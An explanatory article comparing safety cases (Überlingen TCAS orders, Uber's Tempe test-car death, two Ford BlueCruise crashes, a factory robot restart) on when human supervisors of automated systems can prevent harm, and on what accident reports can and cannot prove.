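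ICAO's amended procedures require pilots to follow a TCAS order immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots need not obey if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence. Once a pilot reports a manoeuvre ordered by TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's last instruction. According to an ICAO paper, the pilots' procedures were to take effect in 2003.

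Pilots have good reasons to follow TCAS rather than the controller. TCAS coordinates its orders between the two aircraft, and FlightGlobal reports that its information is more accurate and up to date than the controller's radar. At Überlingen, the controller's screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. BFU argues that only one procedure is acceptable because there may be no time to check with the controller after a TCAS order.

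EUROCONTROL (2007), Europe's air traffic organisation, describes a later encounter that went much better, although TCAS and the controller again gave opposite orders. Both crews followed TCAS and reported doing so, and the controller gave no further instructions. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart.

A rule that crews must follow TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, still fails if one crew breaks it. So since December 2015, the EU has required a newer version that is better at detecting when one aircraft isn't complying and reversing its order to the other.

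### The test car in Tempe

The Überlingen crews had two sources of orders, but the person supervising an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had no useful warning before it killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's November 2019 report found that the sensors on Uber's self-driving car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when it was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to consider that pedestrians might cross the road away from a crossing.

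The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. By then, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

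Full braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 mph, assuming the brakes worked instantly. The Volvo also had its own emergency brake, which Uber switched off during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, this system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the event and reduced the speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

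Uber's design relied on the operator to prevent any collision that its software didn't prevent. The operator had been watching a television show on a phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of operators at work. The safety board named the operator's distraction as the main cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one.

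Uber later removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact, left Volvo's emergency brake on, and put a second person back in the car. The first three changes protect a pedestrian even if nobody in the car is watching.

### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

Unlike Uber's operators, ordinary drivers have no employer checking on them, so the car has to monitor their attention. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain motorways while the driver supervises.

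On 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane at night, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit one of two stationary cars, killing the drivers of both. In each case the Mach-E's driver could have taken over at any time, but neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

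Above 65 mph, the cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise did not slow for stationary vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors might misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, making the car brake without cause. The owner's manual did not mention this limitation, so drivers had little way of knowing about it.

The separate emergency braking system was on in both cars, but it needed high confidence from the camera and radar together to brake. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, and their confidence was too low to trigger braking. The system requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the recordings do not show whether the driver received it. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of emergency brakes to respond to a stationary car at high speed at night.

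The cars' attention monitors also failed. They gave an alert when a driver looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore avoid all alerts while looking at the road only about 4% of the time. The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station and received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and the monitor classified the driver as attentive.

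In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. An image from the car shows what was probably a phone, held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had someone look at a phone in that position, the monitor again recorded them as looking at the road. The driver was also drunk, which the monitor could not detect.

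Better monitoring is already possible. To earn a top safety rating from Euro NCAP, Europe's car-testing programme, a car must have a monitor that detects when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so such a monitor would probably have given another warning.

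NTSB recommended that Ford make similar improvements, keep the emergency brake on whenever BlueCruise is active, and tighten its speed limits, but the agency cannot require these changes. A US rule issued in 2024 requires emergency brakes to prevent a collision with a stationary car at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to 90 mph, including at night. Most new cars have until September 2029 to comply. NTSB estimated that a brake just meeting the rule could have cut the San Antonio impact speed from 74 to about 39 mph, which would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

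### A robot that restarted

In June 2016 a production line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker, entered a robot's enclosure with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her, and she died the next day.

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, found that the company had failed to use lockout procedures, which prevent machines from starting during such work. Workers cut the power and each put a personal padlock on the switch, so nobody can restart the machine until every worker has removed their own lock.

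When the line stopped, the workers may have seemed to be in control, but the machine could still start by itself. Lockout would have given them actual control by preventing a restart. Similarly, a pallet truck that has stopped for a plastic sheet is safe for someone crouching in front of it only if it cannot set off again when the sheet is gone.

Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 to a wilful safety violation. The court fined it $500,000, ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate, and placed it on probation with an outside safety auditor.

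### Different failures need different remedies

The cases differ in what kept the person from preventing the harm:

| Case | Warning | Time to act | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Several alarms, none identifying MCAS | Minutes | The crews could not identify the cause, or could no longer correct it |
| Überlingen | A TCAS order | 36 seconds | No agreed rule on whom to obey |
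| Tempe | An alert 0.2 seconds before impact | None after the alert | A supervisor who was not watching, and a deliberate delay in braking |
| San Antonio | Alerts about the driver's gaze, none about the stopped car | About 12 seconds with a clear view | A supervisor who was not watching |
| Philadelphia | Possibly one in the last 0.2 seconds | Up to about 5 seconds with a clear view | A drunk and probably distracted supervisor |
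| Alabama | Apparently none | Probably very little | A stop that workers treated as a handover |

More time would have helped the Lion Air crew only if they had also had a way to find the cause. The Überlingen crews needed a shared rule, and extra seconds might only have prolonged the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit. In Tempe and San Antonio, the supervisors had several seconds to notice the danger but were looking at screens, so the vehicles needed brakes that worked without them.

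The Uber system in the Tempe crash delayed braking and Ford's BlueCruise limited it, both to avoid stopping for false alarms. This can be reasonable if the person reliably covers the cases that the assistant leaves out. But people tend to stop watching when the assistant drives well for hours, so these designs also weaken the supervision they require.

Prosecutors have charged people in different roles after these accidents. The Tempe operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company. The Philadelphia driver faced charges of homicide by drunk driving, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date. Even a fair conviction may not change the design that let one person's lapse become fatal.

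### What case reports can prove

One well-documented case is enough to disprove the claim that something cannot happen. Investigations have shown that trained crews do not always recognise a misbehaving system within three seconds, and that a driver facing the windscreen may not be watching the road. A good report can also establish what would have changed the outcome, as the analysis of the controller's order at Überlingen did.

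Accident reports cannot show how dangerous a practice is, because investigators mostly study the occasions when it ended badly. Suppose pallet truck workers override the assistant in 800 out of 1,000 dangerous moments and have eight collisions. In the other 200 moments they leave it alone and have two. The risk of collision is 1% either way, but a reader of the ten accident reports might well want to ban overrides because they preceded 80% of the collisions.

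Near misses and saves would supply some of the missing cases, but they are often poorly recorded. The night before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, who cut power to the motor in the tail and landed safely. According to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, the crew's written report was incomplete and the airline did not fix the fault. A full report might have prevented the crash.

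Aviation authorities investigate some events that stop short of an accident. The official Swiss report *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680*, from the Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen, covers a near miss in which both crews reported TCAS collision-avoidance manoeuvres. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus froze in the same position, so the flight computers rejected the correct reading from the third. The aircraft pitched down until the crew switched off part of the system. Nobody was injured, but the incident revealed a weakness in comparing sensors that the 737 MAX crashes could not have shown.

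Hindsight also distorts accident reports. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people rated a historical event's outcome as more likely if they had been told that it happened. Someone who knows about the Überlingen collision may think the controller was reckless to repeat the order to descend. But the radar did not yet show the Boeing descending, and the controller had no equipment that displayed TCAS's instructions. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) begins by reconstructing the events from the separate perspectives of the controller and both crews, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

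It is better still to compare people who faced the same danger without knowing the outcome. In San Antonio, a driver without automation came upon the same stopped Honda shortly before the Ford did and changed lanes in time, which supports the NTSB's view that an attentive driver could have reacted. The Philadelphia evidence is weaker, because the driver just ahead of the Ford avoided the stationary cars but lost control and hit the barriers.

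Recorded data are often more reliable than memory. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, its driver told police that the self-driving software had been on. According to an early account by federal investigators, reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026), the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The right to override could have saved lives in San Antonio and Philadelphia, but by this account it let the driver in Katy defeat the assistant.

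Investigators do not always get such data. The main BlueCruise computer in the San Antonio car recorded nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. Ford says drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). The two investigated crashes do not give a crash rate for those miles, because there may be others that neither Ford nor the authorities have connected with the system.
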